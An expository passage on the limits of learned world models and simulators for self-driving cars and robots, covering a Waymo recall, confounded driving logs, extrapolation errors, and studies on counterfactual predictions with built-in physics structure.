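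Generating a hazard doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water. The article doesn't attribute the problem to the world model, and it is not known whether the affected software had been trained on generated floods.

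When a designer lowers the friction in a physics engine, one number changes and the equations determine the effects. But when an engineer asks a learned model like Waymo's for snow, it generates what usually accompanies snow in its training data. That could include lighter traffic and slower drivers, so the request may be closer to conditioning on snow than to intervening on the weather. The model could also generate realistic snow but let the car brake as if the road were dry. Waymo didn't say in its announcement whether it has tested for either problem.

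Another possible concern is that a simulator and the driver it tests may share errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's driver, its simulator and the critic that evaluates its driving as drawing on one underlying model. If that model is wrong about something, the simulator may not expose the driver's mistake. It is unclear how far this applies to the newer simulator, because that one builds on Genie 3.

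In robotics, *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, presents a learned simulator that predicts how objects such as cloth and boxes move when a two-armed robot handles them. Videos show policies trained only on its output working on a real robot, but the project page gives no success rates. Users can replace the room or draw a different robot arm, but these edits change only the appearance, not the predicted movements. According to the page, the cloth will look strange if a user moves the arms to places the training data never covered.

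### Why a good fit to the log is not enough

A wrong prediction that looks normal is more dangerous than strange-looking cloth, which at least alerts the user. Even a model that fits its training data very well can make such a prediction.

In the earlier example of a single shove, the distance a block slid was inversely proportional to friction. It slid 37.5 cm at a friction of 0.4 and 25 cm at 0.6. A straight line between these two points is off by at most about 1.3 cm within that range, but at a friction of 0.2 it predicts 50 cm, while the block slides 75 cm. More precise data could rule out the straight line, but other curves would fit the whole range perfectly and still be wrong outside it.

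A log can also mislead about conditions it does cover. Suppose human drivers brake when they see a child whom the car's cameras miss. In the log, children often appear just after the car brakes, so a model could learn that braking makes children appear. In their paper on WhatIf, Yang and colleagues show that a model fitted to a log correctly predicts the effect of choosing an action if the log contains everything that influenced the original choices, and if each action was sometimes taken in the situation in question. Trying actions at random while collecting the data helps to satisfy both conditions.

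WhatIf is only a design so far. It would infer hidden properties such as mass and friction from what happened, work out which objects each possible action would affect, and compare the outcomes. The November 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports no results.

Resani and Shi show that a model can easily pick the wrong cause. They simulated four interacting objects along with three irrelevant variables that closely tracked the action during training. A model that had to identify which variable the action directly changed chose an irrelevant one in every test case. Another model predicted the future most accurately of those compared but had no representation of where the action took effect, so low prediction error did not reveal this flaw.

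Resani and Shi's remedy used their paired runs to teach the model which variable changed first. The model then chose correctly in 99.95% of cases, although they had also adjusted another training setting. This remedy requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, which these settings lack.

### A test with reversed charges

In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether learned simulators can predict what happens when the physics changes. They trained small networks on simulated charged particles, then asked for predictions with the sign of the charge reversed. The particles had rotated in the same direction throughout the training data. Ordinary networks learned that direction as fixed and tended to keep predicting it after the reversal. They got the direction right in only 2 of 10 training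 runs in one simulation and 4 of 10 in another.

A second kind of network was right in all 10 runs of both simulations. The researchers had built in some general physics, including how the charge enters the equations:

rate of change = θ · g(state) + h(state)

Here θ is the charge, and the network learns the functions g and h. Changing θ from 1 to −1 reverses the first term, so the network doesn't need any examples with the opposite charge. The same approach worked for gravity in a simulated fluid. A model trained only with gravity at 1.0 was just as accurate at 1.5, where an ordinary network failed completely.

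Wang and colleagues tried ordinary networks with ten thousand to a hundred million parameters and found no size at which they reliably answered the reversed-charge question, though they describe their results on scale as inconclusive. All the systems they modeled were small, simulated and governed by known equations. A video model trained on millions of real scenes has far more varied training data, and this experiment can't show how often such a model would make the same kind of mistake.

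Predicting under new combinations of familiar conditions was easier than predicting under unfamiliar conditions. A network without the built-in equation for charge could still predict the behavior of a new mixture of positive and negative particles, as long as it treated each particle's interactions locally. MoCoDA relies on the same ability when it puts two boxes in a new arrangement.

The built-in equation also has to be right. When the researchers changed a quantity that entered the physics in a different way, such as the width of a particle, errors rose by factors ranging from 7 to a billion. Models that received the missing information succeeded. A designer therefore needs some advance knowledge of how the system responds to a change, which is realistic for gravity but much less so for pedestrians' reactions to a new road layout.

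Giving a model a graph of causes and effects is a more general way to add structure, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* proposes testing this by comparing models with and without such structure on unfamiliar interventions, using equal compute. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* analysed 1,240 training runs and found that, under the largest shift, models with less accurate graphs made worse predictions, with a correlation of 0.59. But the correlation was higher, at 0.69, for a model that never received the graph, so some datasets may make both the graph and the predictions harder to learn.
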